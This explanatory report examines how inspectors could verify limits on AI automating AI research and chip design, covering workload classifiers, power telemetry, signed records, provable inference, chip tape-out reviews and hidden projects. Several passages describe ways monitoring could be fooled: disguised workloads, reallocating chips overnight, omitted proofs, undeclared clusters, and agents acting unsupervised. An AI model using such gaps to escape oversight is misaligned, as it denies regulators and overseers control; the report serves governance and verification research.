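Suppose the classifier labels 30% of transcripts as AI-led research, and the sample shows that it catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly labels 10% of the others. The true share is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 29%, which is close to the raw figure. If the classifier labels only 12% of transcripts, with the same error rates, the true share is about 3%, and the raw figure is about four times the true share.

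### Measuring what the chips do

Inspectors could also classify workloads from physical measurements such as power draw and memory use. These measurements contain much less information than a transcript, so they expose fewer secrets.

When chips train a model, they first run it forwards to get an output. They then work backwards to calculate how to change the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Then they update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the chips' power draw follows a different pattern than in training.

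In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the chips, and the readings reveal no code, data or weights. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, which the researchers had disguised. The company controls the chips that produce the readings, so an inspector would need hardware that prevents tampering.

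An external probe avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power draw of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and used the readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models the classifier had not seen before. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes timing and memory measurements for cases where inspectors can't trust the chip's own software.

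These classifiers learn from labelled examples of different workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the current that a chip draws during each kind of declared work, and later flags anything that doesn't match. On one H200 chip, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

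The method needs an honest and complete recording of the declared work. If the recording is faulty, the monitor may miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording and regularly run a known training job to see whether the monitor flags it, although Kimpson found that this test exposes only some of the faults.

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be quite different, since one alarm is too few to estimate it from. Kimpson also used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than any frontier model. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips at once. These results may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

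Even perfect classification of chip workloads would not show whether a company is automating AI development. An agent writing code for the company's next model and an agent building a customer's website may use the same model on the same kind of chip. In both cases the chip is generating text, and its power draw looks the same. Only the content and purpose of the text differ, so an inspector needs either the content or a trustworthy record of whose job the chip was running. Scher similarly argues that classifying chip activity may be enough to enforce a ban on all training, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research are not so simple.

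### Chips limited to approved models

A government could also try to stop chips from running any model capable of forbidden research. Scher considers a list of approved models, a list of banned ones, and a simpler rule such as a maximum model size. An approved list looks safest, because nobody can reliably show that a model lacks an ability. A developer might get a model onto the list by filtering its training data, removing research skills after training, or training it to refuse such work, but none of these methods is robust yet.

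Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe one way to enforce such a list. A chip would slow itself down unless it regularly received a digitally signed confirmation from the verifying authority, which would first check the chip's records. This would let the authority disable data centres, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

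*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement mechanisms in chips are still largely policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. According to Scher, the closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor track record.

Lists of approved models work better for enforcing a cap on the capability of models used internally than for enforcing a limit on AI's share of the work. But a developer has to run new models before anyone can approve them, so it would need an exception for testing, and inspectors would have to monitor how it used that exception. A list also can't separate a model's uses, since a model that can write good software for customers can write research code too.

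### A day on one cluster

Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 chips. At midnight, 6,000 of them process customers' requests, 3,000 train a new model, and 1,000 run agents that write research code. The table lists what each mechanism could show about this work.

| Mechanism | Customer inference | Training run | Agents writing research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of code | Changes to the software that serves customers | Changes to the training code | The code, but not who chose to write it |
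| Review of training code | – | Any new methods | Nothing until the code reaches a large run |
| Classifier on inference | The subject of each request | Only text that the model generates during training | The task, the instructions and the agent's choices |
| Power and memory readings | Inference | Training | Inference |
| Approved-model check | Whether the model is on the list | A new model that nobody has approved yet | Whether the model is on the list |

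At 2 a.m., when customer demand falls, the company moves 2,000 chips from serving customers to running its agents, and at 8 a.m. it moves them back. This triples the agents' chips overnight, but power readings don't reveal the change because the chips run inference both before and after the move. A classifier run on the transcripts would reveal it, as would accurate job records.

If an AI agent finishes training code and starts an experiment on 64 chips, power readings could show within seconds that the chips have switched to training, but not who started the experiment. The transcript would show that the agent chose the experiment, and the approval log would show whether anyone approved it. The experiment would be too small for the review of large training runs, so that review might not cover the idea until months later, if it works and is used in a large run.

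Suppose a large training run crashes, and an AI agent finds the fault, changes a file and restarts the run while the engineer on duty is in a meeting. Power readings would show a pause, and a code review would show an ordinary bug fix. Inspectors would need the agent's transcript and the restart log to see that AI handled the whole incident.

By midnight, the cluster has supplied 240,000 chip-hours. Leaving aside the small experiment, the power readings indicate that 72,000 went to training and 168,000 to inference. Customers used 132,000 of the inference hours and the company's agents used 36,000. If the company had recorded the overnight hours as customer work, it would have declared only 24,000 for its agents, and its records would have matched the power readings equally well.

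A cluster that did more reinforcement learning would be even harder to interpret, because those training runs include so much inference. Inspectors would need to know which job each chip was working on before they could determine how much time went into training.

### Signed records and repeated work

An inspector could check the 36,000 chip-hours by reading every customer message and research transcript, but neither the customers nor the company would want that. The company could instead prove a narrow claim, such as that its own agents used 36,000 chip-hours, or that one approved model generated all the output from a group of chips.

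A paper by Baker and colleagues, led by the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The plan covers work that uses thousands of chips for months, so a small research project could fall outside its scope.

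Security features inside chips could produce signed records of workloads. A simple version would work as follows:

1. The chip starts only with system software that the inspector has approved.
2. For each job, this software takes cryptographic fingerprints of the program, the model, the data and the result.
3. The chip signs the record with a secret key that the company can't read.
4. The inspector receives the signed fingerprints, but not the code, the model or the data.

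Later, the inspector can choose a record and ask the company to show the material behind it under secure conditions. If the company has altered anything, the fingerprints won't match. The approved software could also be designed to stop the company from skipping or deleting records. With a record for every chip-hour, a company could prove what its declared chips had not done. Under a limit on automation, the record would also have to identify the account that ordered the work, because a customer and a researcher may use the same program and model.

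Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of such records already exists as open-source software, but they doubt current chips are secure enough to rely on. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and repairing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Chips may also come from a manufacturer that the inspecting country doesn't trust. They expect that determined violators could probably get past the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

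**Re-running a sample** depends less on the security of the company's chips. During a training run, the company regularly saves the model's weights and sends the inspector fingerprints of the weights, code and data. The inspector chooses some intervals of the run at random, repeats them on a separate cluster that both sides have secured, and compares the results. Power meters help show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

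Suppose a run lasts 60 days and the company saves the weights every hour, giving 1,440 intervals. Repeating 30 of them would add about 2% to the computing required. If the company lied about 10% of the intervals, the inspector would have a 96% chance of picking at least one false interval (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). If it lied about only one, the chance would be 2%.

A re-run may not match the original results exactly even if the company is honest, because AI chips round their calculations and the outcome depends on the order in which they add numbers. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, or the company has to use software that always calculates in the same order. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is an open problem.

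Inspectors can check agents' output in a similar way. The company records the prompt, the model and the random numbers used to choose each word, and the inspector runs the model again. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the inspector needs the model's weights to do this, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. The secured cluster would have to keep inspectors from copying them.

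### Cryptographic proof of which model wrote a reply

With a cryptographic proof, an inspector can confirm which model produced a reply without having the model's weights. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, an open-source prototype of this method. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements". According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), Anthropic's proposed uses include confirming that hardware is serving inference and that a company serves only approved models.

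The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights. For each reply, it produces a proof that a model with those weights generated the text. The inspector can check the proof on ordinary processors without learning anything about the weights.

These proofs turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials and test them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the tester picks one of *N* points at random, the chance of missing a false equation is at most *d*/*N*. With a degree of one million and 2<sup>124</sup> possible points, the chance is less than one in 10<sup>31</sup>. A real system combines many such tests, so the total chance of error is larger than for one test but can still be negligible.

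Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports the time and storage this required in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

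Two other prototypes from November involve different trade-offs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096. It suits public models because it doesn't hide the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret set of weights. Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to check random parts of the calculation while the company's normal software keeps running. By default it can miss faults that affect less than half of the computation, and stricter settings cost more.

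The table compares the added costs of the different methods. The figure for signed records is for current secure hardware and comes from Song.

| Method | Added computing cost | What the inspector relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | 3% to 15% less output from an H100 | The chip maker's security |
| Re-running a random sample | About 2% for a 2% sample | A secured cluster with access to the model |
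| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of the original inference | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the original computing time | The same, with no protection for secret weights |
| FlashProve-Next | About 103 times the original time for each reply it proves | The same, plus agreed tolerances for error |

At 72 times the original computing, proving all the agents' work in the cluster example would take 2.6 million chip-hours. All 10,000 chips would need nearly eleven days to prove one day of work. But one H100 could prove 300 randomly chosen requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, though that would still roughly double the total computing for the small model in Song's test.

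The sample has to come from a complete list of replies that the company can no longer change. Otherwise, the company could leave out replies it didn't want to prove. Many agent transcripts are also much longer than 1,024 tokens. With Sable, 300 sequences of 16,384 tokens would take one GPU about 33 hours.

The existing proofs also don't fully show that a particular model wrote a particular reply. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choice between possible words, and a reply that somebody cut short still passes.

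FlashProve and Sable also need exact whole-number arithmetic, so they use a converted version of the model. In one test, the most likely next token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A company would have to run its agents on the converted model. Otherwise, its proofs would cover a slightly different model from the one that did the work.

Anthropic used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound. Pogorelec notes that there is no guarantee that the written protocol, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so an inspector would have to audit the checking software before relying on it.

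These proofs would help enforce an approved-model list and might help show that chips were serving inference. If an inspector knew how many tokens a cluster could produce and could confirm that it had produced nearly that many, the inspector could conclude that little capacity was left for hidden training. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best possible performance as another open problem. Even if that problem were solved, a proof that an approved model wrote some code would not show whether the code went to a customer or into the next training run.

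### Checking content in private

A person or a program has to read the agents' work to find out what it was for. Confidential Computing might allow this without showing the text to inspectors. It is a set of chip features that run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, so that neither side can see the other's information. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design meant to let only servers that can prove they are trustworthy read users' data. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing for private safety tests with Anthropic.

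An inspector could use the same approach to run a classifier on every transcript from the declared cluster. For the day in the example, signed records might show that the company's agents used 36,000 chip-hours. The classifier might label 25,000 of those hours as AI development, including 9,000 in which agents worked without human direction. The inspector would receive only these totals, not the transcripts.

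Inspectors would rely on the security of the chips and the accuracy of the classifier. They would have to test the chips, or use separate ones they had secured themselves. The company and the inspectors could measure the classifier's error rates by reading a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts together.

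## Checking whether AI is designing AI chips

Some proposed limits cover AI chips as well as AI models. A better chip lets a company run more experiments and more agents on the same budget, so AI that designs chips can speed up AI development even if training methods stay the same. Chips are easier to inspect than software in one respect, because only a few factories can make advanced ones. Inspectors can measure how well a finished chip performs, but they can't tell from the chip whether AI designed it.

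### From specification to silicon

Suppose a company wants a chip for running language models. Its architects decide how many multiplication units and how much memory the chip needs, and how to connect them. Logic designers write code that describes what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers test that code against the specification, because a fault discovered after manufacture can delay the chip by months. Physical designers then turn the code into a layout that specifies the position of every component and wire. The company sends the layout file to a fabrication plant, a step called tape-out, and the plant takes several months to make the first chips.

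AI now contributes at every stage of chip design. In architecture, *Beacon* (2026) describes language-model agents that search for good combinations of hardware settings for AI chips built from several smaller ones. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reported a start-up's claim that its agents devised a whole new processor architecture. The design delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple type of processor core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning, but these figures come from tests before manufacture.

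Agents that do logic design usually write circuit code directly. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents write in a more abstract language first. Conventional software translated this into circuit code, and the agents then refined the result. Across 11 tasks, these designs ran 2.6 times as fast on average as the ones agents wrote directly.

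Architect Labs, a start-up, announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks. Two people wrote the specification. According to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, AI wrote all the circuit code and the tests, and the checks used commercial design software. So far, Redwood runs only on a reprogrammable chip, and the company used measurements from that chip to project Redwood's performance in silicon.

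Established chip makers report smaller gains on much harder designs. In November, OpenAI described how its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip, and worked on designs for the chip maker AMD. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reported a gain of up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, and said a year of development had reportedly been done in less than five months. At fabrication plants, machine learning helps engineers spot defects and calculate the patterns they print on silicon.

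Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most chip-design software. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that all three now offer agents that operate this software, but that these agents still depend on the older tools. OpenAI and Synopsys are also building a specialised model to run the tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). The agents' dependence on these tools helps inspectors, because an agent that designs a chip leaves traces in the same software that a human engineer would use.

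### What counts as designed by AI

For decades, conventional software has translated circuit code into components and laid them out. A modern chip has billions of components, and nobody places them by hand. If inspectors measured automation by the share of components that software placed, even a chip from 2010 would count as almost entirely automated. The share of circuit code written by AI is 0% for that chip and 100% for Redwood. But people wrote Redwood's specification, so its makers could argue that two humans designed it.

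A ban on chips "substantially designed by AI" would therefore need a baseline, such as a list of older tools that don't count. It would also need a definition of AI. Since 2020 Synopsys has sold a product that uses reinforcement learning to choose settings for its layout software, so a definition that included every system that learns would extend the ban to chips already on sale. A definition limited to agents built on language models would miss the best-known case of AI in chip design.

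### The AlphaChip dispute

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system, later named AlphaChip, could lay out a block of a chip in under six hours. They wrote that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. Google used the system on its own AI chips. AlphaChip places the block's large components, called macros, one at a time, and conventional software then fills in the small ones. Training rewards layouts with short wires and little crowding, and the system can be trained on earlier blocks before it starts a new one.

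In 2023, outside researchers published an evaluation of AlphaChip after rebuilding the parts of the method that Google had not released. AlphaChip generally did worse than simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that tries random changes and mostly keeps those that help. The researchers also found that Google's public code started from a rough layout made by commercial design software, and that the results got worse without it. If they were right, some of AlphaChip's performance came from conventional software.

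The AlphaChip team replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the evaluators had not run the published method. The team said the evaluators had not first trained the system on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too soon and had tested on blocks unlike modern ones. It also cited AlphaChip's use in several generations of Google's chips.

The critics later revised their evaluation, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), to include the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. Simulated annealing and human layouts still did better, with substantially fewer resources. Simulated annealing also did better on a block with 532 macros, about the size that AlphaChip's defenders said it had handled in production. The revision answers the complaint about missing pre-training, but outsiders still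 can't repeat the original comparison because Google has not published the blocks of its own chips. Google's continued use of AlphaChip shows that its engineers found it worthwhile, but not that it beat the alternatives.

So experts who had a published paper, public code and several years still disagreed about how much the AI had contributed. An inspector would have less time and less cooperation from the company. Money is also at stake, since the AlphaChip team has founded a chip-design company, Ricursive. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that it was valued at $4 billion.

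Nobody disputed that AlphaChip had produced the layouts, but people disagreed about whether the chips would have been worse without it. Settling that requires making the layouts again by other means. A rule on AI-designed chips would be much easier to enforce if it were based on which tasks AI performed, regardless of how much difference AI made to the result.

### Banning better chips or banning AI designers

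A government could instead restrict which chips companies may design, regardless of whether they use AI to design them. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty against superintelligence does this by restricting the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". Unlike a ban on AI-designed chips, such a rule would prohibit engineers from designing a faster chip without AI, but would allow a company's AI agents to redesign an old chip without improving it.

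Jalapeño shows how much an inspector could learn from a chip itself. OpenAI reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt at its peak as comparable Nvidia systems. OpenAI also let Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who write for the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis, visit its labs and benchmark the chip, and an inspector could do the same without seeing any design records.

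The rule would still have to define "better". Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives Jalapeño's top speed as 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, against 15 quadrillion for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. That makes Jalapeño about 11% slower per chip, but its power rating is 700 watts, half of Blackwell Ultra's 1,400, so it is about 1.8 times as fast per watt. Jalapeño would stay within a cap on speed per chip set at Nvidia's level but exceed a similar cap on efficiency. A limit on chips for training would not cover Jalapeño, since Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that it isn't designed to train new models. It could still run the agents that do AI research.

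Software can make a chip faster after the inspector has tested it. On Jalapeño, AI-written programs for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions. A company could also switch off part of a chip for the test and turn it on later. Inspectors should therefore cut open a few sample chips and measure features that software can't change, such as the number of multiplication units and the width of the connections to memory.

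None of these measurements would show how much of the Jalapeño chip was designed by AI. In June, OpenAI (2026) said only that its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". In August it added that AI had helped to optimise the arithmetic circuits. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, found that the companies had disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much they had used AI.

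The project's speed doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. Huxiu puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months. The project was therefore 2 to 2.7 times as fast as usual by OpenAI's count, but only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast by Shan and colleagues' count. Broadcom, an experienced chip company, also did much of the work of turning the design into silicon, so neither ratio measures what AI contributed.

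### Tracing a chip back to its designers

To enforce a ban on AI-designed chips, inspectors would have to work backwards from the chip through the records of its design.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chip | The plant and the buyer | Speed, efficiency and physical structure | Who designed it |
| Layout file | The plant and the designer | Exactly what the designer ordered | How the designer arrived at it |
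| Requests for the plant's design kit | The plant | Which organisations are preparing a chip | Whether AI is doing the work |
| Design-software logs | The designer, and partly the software company | Which tools ran, when and on whose account | Whether a person or an agent chose to run them |
| Code history and agent transcripts | The designer, and sometimes an AI company | Who wrote and approved each change | Work done on other systems |

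A designer can't prepare a chip for a plant without its design kit, which contains the plant's manufacturing rules and models of its components. Scher suggests that plants and software companies could work with the verifying authority to restrict their tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. When a company requests a kit would also be a good time to register the project and order the company to keep its design records.

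At tape-out, the company would give the inspector the circuit code, the layout file and the settings of its design software. The inspector could run the same version of the software on the code and check that it produces the same layout, apart from changes that engineers made by hand and can explain. A match would show that the code describes this chip. She could then pick changes at random from the code's history and ask for the transcript and the approval behind each one. Once the plant had made the chip, she could compare a sample with the layout file.

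The link between the code and its author is the weakest. Engineers have long run design software through scripts, so an automated run isn't evidence of AI. Synopsys could recognise the seven agents on its new platform, but *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that these work alongside customers' own agents, which would be harder to identify. Customers often run the software on their own computers, so its maker may know little more than that someone used a licence. The software companies also sell agents to the firms they would be reporting on. And, as in ordinary programming, an engineer can paste in code from a model that keeps no logs.

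Even so, inspectors would be in a stronger position with chips than with software. TSMC of Taiwan, which Fortune (2026) names as Jalapeño's manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. A researcher can test a new algorithm on eight chips and use it the same day, but a chip design has little effect until a plant has spent months making the chips. A government could forbid the plant to start production until inspectors had reviewed the design history.

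That review would need a modest staff of around 24 full-time inspectors. This assumes that 40 AI chips reach tape-out in a year and that each takes as much work to review as METR's assessment of Anthropic, about 28 weeks of one person's time.

A designer could avoid the three software companies by using open-source tools. *NL2GDS* (2026) describes a system that uses such tools to turn a plain-English description into a layout file. But the designer would still need a plant and its kit. Reprogrammable chips like the one that runs Redwood need no new manufacturing, but they are much slower than custom silicon. Redwood's chip runs at 250 megahertz, while Jalapeño runs at 1,700.

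As AI shortens the design stage, inspectors will have less time to watch it. If a company can design a chip in two weeks, an inspector who visits every three months could miss the whole project. Manufacture would still take months, so the best point for a mandatory review is tape-out, when the finished design goes to the plant. The company should have to prove its case before the plant starts work, because once the chips exist, their owners will want to use them.

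## Projects that are not declared

Inspectors can review a chip design at tape-out because they know which plant will make the chip, but they can't review a cluster of chips that its owner never listed. Suppose one company in ten runs a hidden project away from its declared sites, and inspectors visit only the declared sites. They would get the same clean result whether or not a company had a hidden project, so a company that passed would still have a one-in-ten chance of running one.

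The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that inspectors visit the facilities that states have declared and check that the declarations are complete and accurate. They might find an unlisted production line in a declared factory, but not a factory that the state left out of its declaration.

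Scher considers three kinds of potential violator: a secret state programme, an established AI company, and academics or other small groups with few resources. Scher finds secret data centres the hardest problem, because they can run both the experiments and the AI systems that plan them. How easy such a data centre is to find depends largely on how many chips it needs.

### How few chips an idea needs

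Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that eight H100 chips would have been enough to develop about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind the two models' initial training. For each one, Barnett added up the computing operations in the original research paper's experiments and noted the hardware if the paper gave it.

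One of the 36 was the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

Eight H100s draw about 5.6 kilowatts at full power, less than many home chargers for electric cars. Scher calls this much computing capacity "effectively undetectable".

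Barnett's figures probably understate what the research took. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each idea built on, and most later tests at larger scale. They also exclude the unpublished methods of closed companies and all work after a model's initial training. But researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less.

The amount of hardware used to develop new methods was also slightly more than doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, which investigators would have a much better chance of finding. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so a project with few chips might not follow the trend.

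### Why ideas return to large clusters

Large training runs weed out ideas that work only in small experiments. They also matter because some of the best ideas bring most of their benefit only at large scale.

Earlier research estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain on small models by removing innovations and measuring the loss. They could account for an improvement of less than 100 times, even after adding estimates for innovations they had not tested.

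Two changes explained most of the gap, because their benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older type of network to Transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together they made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. That share is an extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million weights.

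The Transformer fits both sets of findings. Its inventors needed very few chips to discover it, but developers got most of the benefit by training large models. A hidden project that found something similar would need a large cluster to make full use of it, and if that cluster were monitored, inspectors reviewing the training code could find it.

Some improvements don't need that step. In interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a paper by the research institute Forethought, AI researchers mentioned better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A small project could test such improvements on a model it already had.

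### Does compute limit automated research?

A hidden project with few chips might still have plenty of AI labour. Researchers disagree about how much that labour could make up for having too little computing power to run experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, extra labour achieves less and less unless compute grows too.

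Two models fitted to the same 27 observations gave opposite answers. The simpler one put the elasticity at 2.58. The other assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, and it put the elasticity at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The data were also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, which could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time.

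Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that sceptics of runaway progress have used. If compute and labour have equal weight, it is

pace = (½*C*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>,

where *C* is compute and *L* is labour, both relative to today, and *ρ* is −0.2. With compute fixed and unlimited labour, the pace can rise to at most 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times today's. Forethought gives the ceiling as about 30.

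A hidden project with less compute has a proportionally lower ceiling. The table applies each view to a project with 1% of a leading company's research compute and unlimited AI labour.

| View of compute and labour | Elasticity | Highest possible pace, relative to the company today |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is useless without more experiments | 0 | 1% |
| Sceptics' formula | 0.83 | 32% |
| Labour can largely replace compute | 2.58 | No ceiling |

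The true figures would be lower, because AI researchers need chips too. Extra copies help only if the project can divide the work among them and combine the results. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explores this constraint. But the range is wide enough to change how much a government should worry about a small hidden cluster.

The Forethought essay concludes that there is a good chance compute would not slow a software-driven explosion until its late stages. The researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could learn more from each one. They suggested that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster.

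Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, and report an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments. In their rough calculation, acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9%, based on a staff survey that they think overstates the gain, but they expect the figure to rise.

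Other models leave the question open. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, but their assumptions rule out a runaway driven by software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute. Until someone runs such an experiment, regulators have little basis for choosing a cluster size below which hidden research would be harmless.

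### When the researchers are copies

While people still do the essential research, a hidden project needs both experts and chips. The experts are few, so investigators can interview many of them and notice when several leave for an unidentified employer. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and the weights of a capable model. It could add researchers by copying the model, so investigators would have no recruitment to notice.

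Security at AI companies can help investigators detect undeclared projects. If a company discovers that somebody has stolen its model weights, investigators have a reason to look for a project using them. But Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state, and no government can recall a model that its developer has already published.

Automation also helps investigators in some ways. AI agents leave logs of work that human researchers could settle in an unrecorded conversation. If investigators reached a hidden cluster with its logs intact, they might reconstruct the project in more detail than any witness could remember. Monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, as Scher notes. For example, a government could require a record of everything a model writes, but probably not of everything an engineer writes.

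These advantages depend on investigators having access to the project's activity. If a hidden project used a declared company's models, its requests would be in that company's transcripts. If the project had its own chips and model weights, investigators would have to find the cluster first.

### What could find a hidden project

Scher expects intelligence agencies to be the most effective means, besides whistleblowers, of finding covert projects. An agency can look for payments for rented chips or specialist staff, intercept communications, or recruit someone close to the work. Police could also run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project or chip owners willing to supply one.

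Physical evidence is more useful for large projects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting and power monitoring to locate chips. Satellite images can show roughly how large a data centre is but, as Harack and colleagues point out, not what it is computing. In earlier arms control the weapons were often visible from above, and until 1987 nuclear arms agreements relied on each side's own satellites and other intelligence.

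Published research can also help inspectors find undeclared projects. The IAEA systematically collects scientific literature to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI authority could do the same. Scher expects this to work best against people who break the rules openly, for example because they oppose a ban and want to share their results.

None of these methods has a known success rate for AI projects, but an invented example shows the benefit of using several. Suppose tips, financial records and intercepted communications each have an independent 20% chance per year of exposing a project. Together they have a 49% chance of exposing it within a year and a 74% chance within two. If automation let the project finish in six months, the chance of exposing it before it finished would be only 28%.

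Finding nothing for a year would also be only modest reassurance. If the chance that a country had a hidden project was 10% at the start of the year, it would still be about 5% at the end.

### Challenge inspections

Investigators who have a suspicion need a way to visit an undeclared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided one since 1997. Any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, and that state may not refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever used this right.

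Governments have had occasions to use challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) proposed one after an attack in Douma killed about 43 people in 2018. Governments instead relied on special investigations that they created outside the convention's inspection system to examine chemical attacks in Syria.

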